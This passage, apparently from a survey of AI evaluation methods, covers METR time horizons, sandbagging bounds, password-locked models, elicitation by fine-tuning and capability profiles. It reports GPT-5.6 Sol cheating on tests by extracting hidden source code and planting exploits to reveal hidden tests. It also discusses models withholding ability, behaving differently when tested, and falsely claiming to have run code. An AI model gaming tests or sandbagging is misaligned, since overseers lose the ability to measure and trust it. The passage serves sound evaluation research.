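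For horizons longer than the best estimate, the loss never rises above 2.6, the value it would have if the model solved 80% of tasks at every length. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 3.8 hours to infinity. The results give only a lower bound, as they would for a perfect score, even though this model failed 12 tasks. To get an upper bound, testers need clear evidence that the model fails more often on longer tasks.

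METR found the same trade-off in real data. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. With those failures replaced, the slope rose from about 0.41 to 0.65, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

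A modelling mistake had a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's software penalised steep slopes, and removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

One possible solution is to give every model the same slope. In METR's tests on held-out task families, this version predicted results better than any other curve METR tried. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. In the invented example, fixing the slope at 0.42 narrows the interval to about 5.6 to 50 hours. But the upper end then depends on the assumption that the new model's success declines with task length at the same rate as older models' success, and the new model's own results can barely test that assumption.

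The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model did exceptionally well on five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, and these account for almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

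### Scaffolds and token limits

Human completion times don't separate a model's ability from the effect of its elicitation setting. METR first tries the model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main suite with limits on tokens and time, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR therefore estimates ability under the best of a few settings, which may differ between models.

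After moving to new testing software in January, METR compared it with the old software by running five models on the original tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more tasks with the old software, and their horizons were 9.2 and 94 minutes with it, compared with 6.0 and 78 minutes with the new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, but the change in its task scores wasn't statistically significant. On the enlarged suite, METR ran three models with both, and each model's two horizons were very similar, so the change of software probably wasn't a large source of error.

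Token limits could matter more for long tasks, as they did in AISI's cyber tests. METR checks that models have enough tokens, which should catch runs that hit the limit, but a published horizon doesn't include a curve showing how it would change with a larger budget.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

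The horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the horizon describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | solving tasks within the rules, given how often the model breaks them |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | solving tasks in the attempts where the model didn't cheat |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | n/a | passing the scorer by any means |

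The first row shows METR's standard method. The upper limit in the second row is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

An invented example shows how scoring alone can produce gaps like these. Suppose that in 10 attempts at tasks of a given length, a model succeeds honestly 4 times, fails honestly 3 times and cheats 3 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The gap between 40% and 70% is 1.25 logits. If that gap were the same at every task length and the slope were 0.41 logits per doubling of length, the highest horizon would be about eight times the lowest.

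The problem is both a shortage of data and a disagreement about which quantity to estimate. Thousands more long tasks would narrow each interval, but the intervals would settle around different values. A company that wants work done within its rules has reason to prefer the first row, because a solution obtained by cheating is useless to it. Someone assessing a dangerous capability would want to know how often the model could solve the tasks if cheating were impossible, which none of the three rows measures.

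The first and third rows do give rough limits for it. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model would have solved none of those tasks honestly, and counting every one as a success assumes that it would have solved them all. The limits are rough because extra successes on short tasks can steepen the curve and lower the horizon, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives the right answer only if, among tasks of the same length, the model cheats as often on those it could solve honestly as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts overrepresent tasks it can solve, and 71 hours is too high.

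Testers could get closer to this ability by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. They could also change the instructions, since METR believes that the prompt and task wording influence how often a model cheats. Changing the instructions would create a new elicitation setting, and the resulting horizon would describe the model under those instructions.

METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

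### Adding longer tasks

The obvious way to narrow the confidence interval is to add longer tasks, which has worked before. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Narrowing the interval can take many such tasks, however. If the invented model with a horizon of 15.7 hours also attempts ten 32-hour tasks and solves 4, the upper end of its interval becomes finite but is still about 600 hours. If it attempts thirty and solves 12, the interval is about 7 to 68 hours. Getting three successful human times for each of the thirty tasks would take 2,880 hours of skilled work, well over a year for one person, and failed attempts would add to that. Using estimated times instead would save money but bring back the errors in task length.

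*BRIDGE* suggests a way to estimate task lengths without timing people on every task. Its fitted line can convert difficulties estimated from AI scores into human times, and the paper applies this to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The method is of little help with the hardest tasks, because a task that every model fails has no finite difficulty estimate.

The relationship between human time and difficulty might also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the nearly straight line to continue past a day. If it flattened again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could rise from one day to several with little increase in ability.

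Testers can also look for failures on tasks that aren't defined by their length. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Such tests can still register improvement, but without human times or results for many models, testers can't place them on METR's scale. Measurement also remains difficult for METR. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming more difficult to measure.

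### Judging how models solve easy tasks

A pass/fail score doesn't record how a model reached its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, examines whether the transcripts of correct answers can show which models are stronger.

The researchers recreated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They treated an item as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. They measured each new model's ability with IRT on the remaining, harder items, then tried to predict that ability from correct answers to at most 100 saturated items.

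The best method used a language model as a judge. It read two correct transcripts for the same item and had to choose the one from the more capable model. The researchers assumed that

log-odds of preferring A to B = k × (ability of A − ability of B)

and estimated k from comparisons between reference models, whose abilities they knew. Suppose k is 0.9 and the judge prefers a new model to a reference in 80 of 100 comparisons (invented figures). The log-odds are 1.39, so the new model's ability is about 1.5 units above the reference's. The actual procedure smooths these counts slightly and takes a weighted average over all references and benchmarks, with a prior centred on the average reference model.

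For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. Typical errors were therefore about 0.5 units instead of 1.2.

That baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress in half a year. In coding in early 2026, the judge's mean squared error was 0.11, about the same as the variance of the eight new models' overall coding ability estimates. Predicting the new models' true average for each of them would therefore have worked about as well, without reading a transcript. In late 2025 the new models varied much more, and the judge clearly did better than such a guess.

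The method did best in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts include tool use. It also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, although their reasoning was hidden. But it failed when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. Judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, because k no longer described how transcripts related to ability. A tester facing a new kind of model could not detect this from saturated items alone.

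More items don't reliably help either, because a judge with a consistent bias repeats it on every item. In at least one case, adding items made the judge's predictions worse. On one physics question, the judge preferred a transcript with a full derivation to a shorter one and praised its rigour, but missed an error in the derivation. The method also needs strong reference models with known abilities, and removing the strongest references hurt its predictions far more than removing the weakest. Someone therefore still needs harder tasks to measure those references.

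## Models that may withhold ability: when a score is only a lower bound

The estimates so far assume that a model performs as well as its setting allows. A scaffold or a token limit can lower a score, but testers can change either and measure the difference. A model may also score lower than it could in the same setting by withholding ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers can't rule this out, a failure no longer shows that the task was too hard for the model.

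### A range instead of an estimate

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Let p be its success rate in tests and q the rate it would reach with full effort. Withholding can only lower a score, so the shortfall, q − p, is zero or more, and an observed rate of 40% is consistent with any q from 40% to 100%.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a parameter partially identified if more than one of its values is compatible with the distribution of the observed data. For example, if 40% of a survey sample say yes and the other 60% don't reply, the share who would say yes is between 40% and 100%. A failed task is like a missing reply, because the model might have been able to solve it. Researchers long described partial identification results simply as bounds. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), formal analysis of partial identification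 began with Manski's work in 1989.

The profile likelihood for q is flat above 40%, because the analyst can refit the shortfall to match the data perfectly at any value in that range. Below 40%, the shortfall would have to be negative, so the fit worsens, and the loss of fit reaches the 95% cutoff of 3.84 at about 31%. The interval therefore runs from 31% to 100%. More tests of the same kind would move only the lower end. If the model solved 4,000 of 10,000 tasks, the interval would run from 39% to 100%.

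Harder tasks don't help either. Failures normally supply the upper bound on ability, as the single miss did in the example with 20 items, but they can't do so if the model might have withheld a correct answer. An upper bound requires an assumption about the shortfall:

| Assumption | Range for q with unlimited tasks | 95% interval with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40% to 100% | 31% to 100% |
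| the model withholds at most a fifth of the tasks it could solve | 40% to 50% | 31% to 62% |
| full effort | 40% | 31% to 50% |

Under the second row's assumption, p is at least 0.8 × q, so q is at most p / 0.8. Only assuming full effort gives a single estimate instead of a range, and the test results can't confirm either assumption.

Possible withholding makes a comparison between two models more uncertain than either model's score. If one model solves 40% of the tasks, a second solves 60%, and both may be withholding ability, the second model's lead at full effort could be anything from −40 to 60 percentage points.

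*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953, and gave them up because they were often too conservative. For dangerous abilities, though, the lower bound can be enough to act on. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 30% of these tasks, the result of 40 out of 100 triggers them whether or not the model was withholding ability. Without an assumption about the model's effort, a score of 10% would not show whether it can reach 30%. The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine, so testers still have to rule out cheating and leaked answers.

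### What replies alone can establish

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives a one-sided result that doesn't depend on statistics. Mahran describes each agent, whether a model or the judge grading it, by its partition, which groups together the inputs the agent can't tell apart. The argument's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on which group the input belongs to.

In one of Mahran's examples, an input is a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. A judge that reads only the final answer has ten groups of two. Two theorems describe what this judge can learn about a model:

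- **Detection from below.** A model that misreads 8 as 3 must reply identically to two solutions that differ only in that digit. If no reply is acceptable for both, the model fails at least one of them, provided the judge tests both.
- **Emulation from above.** A model that also reads the reasoning can reply exactly as a model that reads only the final answer would. The judge then can't tell which of the two it is testing.

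Passing every test therefore shows that the model draws at least the distinctions the judge draws. For a failure to show that the model misses a distinction, the model must be cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever its partition allows. Cooperation plays the same role here as full effort in the table. A judge that also read the reasoning could confirm that a cooperative model reads it too, but couldn't distinguish a model that hides this ability from one that lacks it.

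The theorems apply to a model that doesn't change and carries nothing over from one question to the next. The guarantee of detection also requires the judge to test every relevant input, which is impossible in practice. Random sampling of replies weakens the guarantee further, because a model that can't tell two inputs apart may pass on both by luck. The chance of this is at most 1 in 4 if the judge tests each input once, and at most 1 in 1,024 if the judge tests each five times.

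The theorems are also about distinctions, which are necessary but not sufficient for success at a task. Mahran's basic test accepts any reply that the judge can't tell apart from the input. A language model that can repeat its prompt passes even if it can do nothing else, so the floor is weak evidence of ability. Emulation from above shows that no set of replies from an unchanged model can rule out withholding. It doesn't show that real models withhold ability, or that they could work out the replies needed for an exact imitation.

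### Behaviour in tests and in use

In February, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a related result about alignment, which concerns whether a model follows the intended norms rather than what it is able to do. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe a finite set of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour can depend on information that is correlated with being tested.
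3. Two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

Each possible test result then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no analysis of the results can favour one over the other. This conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already implies that the tests can't separate the hypotheses. The theorem doesn't show how often such pairs arise for real models, and Santos-Grueiro says it is not a universal impossibility result. Wider testing can eliminate some pairs, whereas in Mahran's argument the ambiguity remains even after the judge has tested every input.

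A corollary is more useful for estimating ability. Let I be the information, in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), that the model's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or used. The probability of any outcome can then differ between tests and use by at most

√(2 × I)

If I is 0.005 nats, the limit is 0.1, so a model that solves 40% of tasks in tests would solve at most 50% of the same mix of tasks in use. 0.005 nats is so little information that, if half of all prompts came from tests, even the best possible guess about a prompt's source would be right at most 55% of the time.

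This would provide the missing limit on the shortfall, but testers would struggle to establish it. Even if one classifier can't tell test prompts from real ones, a better one might. The corollary also covers only withholding that differs between tests and use, so it gives no upper bound on the ability of a model that underperforms in both.

### Scoring elicitation against a known answer

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) changes the model, so it can bring out ability that the unchanged model's replies don't show. To measure how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know.

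In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models that withhold ability. Each one performs at full strength when the prompt contains a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ground truth, and an elicitation method is judged by how much of the gap between the two scores it closes without the password. If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it (invented figures), a method that raises the score to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

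Greenblatt and colleagues worked mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters, required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often recovered hidden performance in others.

Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, scores often stayed far below the password score, no matter how many examples the researchers used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but did worse in mathematics when the model's initial answers were too poor to learn from. The need for good demonstrations is a concern for the strongest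 models, because people may be unable to write them for tasks beyond their own ability.

Results like these could help testers set a limit on the shortfall. If fine-tuning had always brought password-locked models to at least 80% of their password score, a tester might assume the same for a new model, as in the second row of the table. That assumption would be an extrapolation, and Greenblatt and colleagues caution that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out and that their results depend on how firmly they locked each model.

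*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later compared more methods, also using models with abilities hidden behind a password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Giving examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well, while steering the model's internal activations was ineffective.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), however, found that a different way of editing activations matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, though it failed on a more resistant kind. The edit requires about 40 pairs of answers, one honest and one that withholds the ability, and for the password-locked models the honest answers were obtained with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*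 (2026) points out that a tester who knows the password doesn't need elicitation, and tries to recover the ability without the password.

Researchers have also added random noise to models' weights. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025) in which the noise significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where the model had been instructed to underperform. Models working at their true ability got worse as the noise increased.

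Password-locked models are still a standard way to test elicitation methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) still treated the score with the password as the true upper limit for elicitation. It also included a model designed to resist training-based elicitation as much as possible, making it a harder test than the 2024 models.

### When fine-tuning teaches the ability

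*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of the withholding models in its exercise, but sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not withholding. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was withholding ability. The training may have taught it something new, in which case the new score overstates the ability it had before.

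Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 70% (invented figures). The model's original ability was at least 70% if the training taught it nothing new, and at most 70% if the training recovered everything it had withheld. The tester needs both assumptions to conclude that the original ability was exactly 70%. With neither, the tester knows only that it was between 40% and 100%.

A tester who wants to know what users could do after fine-tuning the model on 500 examples can do the same fine-tuning and report the score, whether the training elicited the ability or taught it. The distinction matters when the tester wants to know what the model can do as released, or how easily someone with fewer resources could obtain the ability.

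### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learns during fine-tuning. If a model gives the correct answer a probability P, its loss on that example is −log₂ P bits, which is also the length of the message needed to convey the answer to someone who has the same model. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the loss on each of n training examples just before the model first trains on it, and subtracts what n new examples would cost the finished model:

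EDL = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) − n × final test loss

In an invented example, two models learn to answer questions with four options, using 1,000 training examples each. Over training, each model raises the probability it gives the correct answer from 25% (a loss of 2 bits) to 80% (a loss of 0.32 bits).

- **Elicited.** The first model reaches 80% after one example. Only that example costs more than the final loss, so the EDL is 2 − 0.32, or about 1.7 bits.
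- **Taught.** The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples. The average excess is about 0.84 bits, and the EDL is about 840 bits.

The two models have the same score before training and the same score after it, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 500. A single label can indicate which of several skills a model should use, and that skill may be far more complex than the label. With four equally likely options, one example adds at most 2 bits to the EDL, so a large improvement from so few bits suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

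EDL has some properties that a measure of learning should have. Its expected value is 0 when the labels are random, because memorising them doesn't help on new examples. It is also never negative in expectation, as long as no training step is expected to make predictions on new data worse. But Donoway and colleagues show that EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and data, so testers should hold settings such as the learning rate fixed when comparing models. Learning the answer format also adds bits to EDL, so the researchers recommend scoring only the answer itself.

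In simplified models of learning, teaching an AI model a new skill might look different from eliciting one it already has. If a task requires 100 separate facts and each example supplies one at random, seeing them all takes about 520 examples on average. The information gained per example can rise as the AI model approaches full coverage and then fall. When an example only points to an existing skill, most of the gain comes at the start.

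The paper offers these as illustrations and leaves the experiments to companion work. *Bits That Count* reports that, in many cases, a few bits in a single example are enough for a language model to reach a large share of its maximum performance when the ability is elicited rather than taught. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trained parameters instead of the data. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap.

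No particular number of bits separates eliciting an ability from teaching one, because a simple new rule may take few bits to teach and a well-hidden ability may take many to recover. A low EDL with a large gain is still good evidence for raising the lower bound on the original ability. When the EDL is high, it is unclear how much of the gain is new.

### Limiting how many parameters may change

In November, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on behaviours instead of abilities in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. If a model already has a behaviour that it rarely shows, a small change should be enough to bring it out, whereas a model without the behaviour should need a larger one.

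They fine-tune a model on clear examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, but update only a randomly chosen fraction of the trainable parameters. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by its score when all the trainable parameters are updated. A ratio near 1 means updating the fraction worked about as well as updating them all. The ratio means little on its own, so they compare it with the ratio for a model believed to lack the behaviour, or for a different behaviour in the same model.

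The first test used five models with known hidden behaviours, such as leaving out obvious risks, and a control for each. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the models from their controls. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, all five models showed their behaviour more strongly than the controls did. The method also distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from seven models that other researchers had built, most clearly when 10 to 20% of the parameters were trained.

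Two tests used behaviours that nobody had planted on purpose:

- **Apparent distress in Gemma3-27b-it.** Training 15 to 25% of the parameters brought out about as much distress as training all of them. Two control models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, showed a clearly lower ratio at those fractions.
- **False claims of having run code in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.** At 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

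The gap between 0.64 and 0.00 may not be entirely due to hidden behaviour, because developers commonly train models not to insult users or recommend drugs, and such training could make these behaviours harder to learn. This objection doesn't apply to the controls for Gemma, which were answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Gemma needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn either one properly.

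The right fraction of parameters to train is hard to know in advance. If too few can change, the model learns nothing, and if all of them can, models with and without the behaviour end up looking alike. The threshold can vary even for one behaviour. Kane and colleagues report that Gemma needed 15 to 25% of the parameters to show full distress in the comparison with other models, but only 5% in the comparison with other behaviours, although the training examples were the same. They haven't compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

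The method would be harder to apply to withheld ability. All of these models can express distress or give lazy answers, so the experiments measure how readily a behaviour appears, not whether the model has the skill for it. To test for a hidden ability in chemistry, for example, testers would need a control model that has similar general skill but is known to lack that ability, and a low test score can't prove the lack. An older or smaller model is the obvious choice, but it might need larger changes only because it learns more slowly.

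## Capability profiles: estimating several abilities at once

To find a hidden ability in chemistry, testers must distinguish it from general skill, which they can't do with a single number per model. A capability profile instead estimates a separate ability for each domain or skill.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimate eight abilities, including language, factual memory and planning, for six models from Google and OpenAI. They collected 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability every question demands. For each ability a question needs, they calculate a margin, the model's ability minus the demand. They then assume that

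log-odds of success = intercept + combined margin

where the combined margin is a kind of average over the abilities that the question needs. The intercept raises or lowers success on every question.

### Shape and level

In an invented example, a model has abilities of 2 in coding, 1 in mathematics and 0 in chemistry, with an intercept of 0. On a coding question with a demand of 1, its log-odds of success are 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, or a 73% chance. Abilities of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 with an intercept of 0.5 give the same log-odds, 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1. Both sets of values also give the same log-odds on every other question, including those that need several abilities, because lowering every margin by 0.5 lowers their average by 0.5, and the higher intercept offsets this.

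The Epoch index has the same shift ambiguity, but here it occurs within one model's profile. If each model has its own intercept, its results determine the shape of the profile (the differences between abilities) but not its level (the average of the abilities). Coding is 1 above mathematics in both versions. The profile likelihood for coding ability is therefore flat, while the one for the gap between coding and mathematics can give a finite interval.

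Prunty and colleagues checked this on 20 simulated agents whose true abilities they knew. With a separate intercept for each agent, the estimated shapes correlated with the true ones at 0.92, but the estimated levels correlated at only 0.12. When all agents shared one intercept, the correlation for level rose to 0.98 and the one for shape stayed at 0.92. The method correctly identified which of two agents suited a task better only 53% of the time with separate intercepts, compared with 90% with a shared one.

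The shared intercept works so well partly because the simulated agents all had the same intercept, which may not be true of real models. If testers give one model a worse prompt, a fit with a shared intercept will underestimate that model's ability.

### What poor elicitation does to a profile

Suppose the invented model reaches abilities of 2, 1 and 0 under good elicitation, and the testers use a worse setting:

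| Setting | Coding | Mathematics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers every ability by 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lowers coding by 2 and the others by 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the profile keeps its shape, so the testers can still tell that the model is better at coding than at chemistry, and by how much. They can't tell whether it is good enough at chemistry to be dangerous. In the third row, mathematics wrongly appears to be the model's strongest subject. Changing the intercept can't correct this because it moves all three abilities together.

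Uneven effects are probably normal. Larger token budgets, for example, raised scores far more on FrontierMath than on HealthBench Hard. Prunty and colleagues expect scaffolds to have uneven effects too. A background program that tracks objects would make up for a model's poor grasp of object permanence, the lowest of the eight abilities on average, without improving its factual memory. Their profiles describe models without such help. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that performance on agent benchmarks depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. If a profile takes coding ability from agent tasks and knowledge from plain questions, its coding estimate therefore includes a large scaffold effect, while its knowledge estimate includes none.

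Testers can look for this distortion by running the model in a second setting. Even if all the abilities rise by the same amount, the two settings could share a fault, such as a missing chemistry tool, that holds down one ability in both.

### How abilities combine on one question

The shape also depends on how the margins combine. Under a plain average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, while at the other extreme the weakest ability limits success. Prunty and colleagues tried five versions of a rule that ranges between these two and chose an intermediate one. They had trouble recovering the three abilities that nearly every question needs when they used the plain average, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73, compared with 0.83 to 0.92 under the chosen rule.

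For each version, however, Prunty and colleagues simulated the answers with the same rule they then fitted. The comparison shows which rule would make profiles easiest to recover if real models followed it, but it is not evidence that they do. The paper leaves that question to future work.

The chosen rule also makes high abilities hard to measure. Factual memory averaged 5.6 across the six models, although every question's demand was below 5. Raising an ability that is already well above the demand hardly changes the predictions, so the answers give little more than a lower bound, as a perfect score would.

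### Rotation

Prunty and colleagues decided what their eight abilities were before fitting anything. Many other methods let the data define the abilities, or dimensions, which creates a further ambiguity. With two dimensions, a common formula is

log-odds = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two dimensions, and b sets its overall difficulty. If an analyst draws abilities and discriminations as points on a plane and turns the whole plane, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ stays the same. The table shows an invented example with a turn of 45 degrees:

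| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's abilities | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Model B's abilities | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| The item's discriminations | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ for either model | 2 | 2 |

Before the axes are rotated, A and B look like specialists in different fields. Afterwards, they are equally good on the second dimension and differ only on the first. The rotation doesn't change any of the predictions. Because rotation can give A any value from −2 to 2 on the first dimension, the profile likelihood for that ability is flat over this range, even if the analyst fixes the zero and the unit of both dimensions.

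A Q-matrix can prevent the rotation. It is a table with a row for each item and a column for each named skill, containing a 1 where the item needs the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. Suppose one item needs only algebra and another only geometry, so their discriminations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation would make both items depend on both skills, which the zeros rule out. The column names prevent the analyst from swapping the two skills, and neither skill can be reversed if the model requires that more skill never lowers the chance of a correct answer.

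The zeros in a Q-matrix limit how the analyst can mix the skills, so a matrix full of 1s sets no limit. If two skills always occur together, their columns are identical and the analyst can still mix them. Prunty and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their demand ratings. Questions that demanded a lot of one ability often demanded a lot of several others, so they merged 16 abilities into eight.

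### SkillEval: the same profile in every run

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a Q-matrix for 9,523 questions from five benchmarks and used it to profile 3,811 language models. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills that each question requires, about three per question. The researchers grouped the resulting 13,276 different labels by meaning into 100 skills. They then used a neural network to estimate each model's mastery of each skill from its answers, constrained so that higher mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success.

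SkillEval was trained five times from different random starting points. On each dimension, the tested models' values in one run were compared with their values in another, and the average correlation was 0.96. For IRTNet, a neural model whose dimensions have no assigned meaning, the average correlation between runs was about 0.

Rotation explains only part of that gap, because the runs also disagreed in ways that no rotation can undo. When Arda and colleagues rotated IRTNet's profiles to align them as closely as possible between runs, the correlation rose only to 0.43 with 232 dimensions, 0.17 with 512 and 0.10 with 1,024. The lower correlations at higher dimensions suggest that the number of dimensions matters too, and the comparison includes no unconstrained model with 100 dimensions, the number that SkillEval uses.

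An unstable profile can still predict well. On questions held out of training, IRTNet had an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.72 for SkillEval. SkillEval was better at predicting a model's score on each benchmark. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, its correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for IRTNet.

### Is a stable profile a valid one?

All five SkillEval runs used the same Q-matrix. A fixed table that assigned questions to skills at random could also give similar profiles in every run, because it too would keep the dimensions the same. The figure of 0.96 therefore doesn't show that the dimension named "quadratic formula" measures skill with the quadratic formula. It also doesn't account for variation in the Q-matrix itself. When the researchers ran the skill extraction twice on the same mathematics and science questions, the word overlap between the two sets of labels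 was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical.

Arda and colleagues checked validity in several ways. In one check, three annotators with engineering degrees judged whether the question needed the skill in each of 780 question-skill pairs, and a majority said it did in 83.6% of them. This check can detect skills wrongly assigned to a question, but not skills that are missing.

A harder check is whether mastery of a skill predicts accuracy on new questions assigned to that skill. The correlation is 0.73, but a model that is good at everything would score well on both. Adjusting for each model's overall accuracy lowered the correlation to 0.35, and randomly shuffling the questions between skills within each benchmark still gave 0.22. The correlation fell to 0.135 after adjusting for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and to 0.021 after adjusting for accuracy on 38 subtasks of the benchmarks.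 On this evidence, the 100 skills add almost no information to ordinary subtask scores.

The profiles also transferred poorly. The researchers trained the system without two of the benchmarks and used it to pick a model for each question in them. On IFEval, its picks were right 41% of the time, compared with 44% for random picks and 73% for always using the strongest model. Only 23% of IFEval's questions involved a skill that was absent from the training set, so most of the failure must have another cause.

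SkillEval's results also suggest that no single rule for combining skills suits every question. Models that had mastered both skills for a puzzle about trading books solved it 74% of the time, while models with only one solved it 22% or 33% of the time, depending on which one they had. On a writing task, models with only the more useful skill did slightly better (97%) than models with both (93%). Only the puzzle results look like a bottleneck, though the fitted profiles determine which models count as having mastered a skill.

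### Ability and reasoning length

Another kind of profile adds information about how a model works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, estimate a model's ability together with its "speed", which they infer from the number of tokens it writes before giving its answer. They adapted the idea from educational tests that record how long students take. The model has two parts:

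P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + b)

log(reasoning length) = ω − φ × speed + random variation

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the sigmoid. Each item has parameters a and b for correctness (a higher b means an easier item) and ω and φ for length. Across models, ability and speed follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

The first equation leaves out speed and the second leaves out ability, so these two dimensions can't rotate into each other. In effect, the equations contain a Q-matrix. Xu and colleagues fix the averages at 0 and the variances at 1, and prove that two further conditions are enough to determine the item parameters and ρ:

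1. At least three items have a non-zero a, and at least three have a non-zero φ.
2. The values of a add up to more than 0, and so do the values of φ.

Three items are needed because the correlation between two items fixes only the product of their standardised discriminations, while the three correlations among three items fix all three values except for their sign. The second condition settles the sign. These are conditions for structural identifiability, which assumes data from an unlimited number of models.

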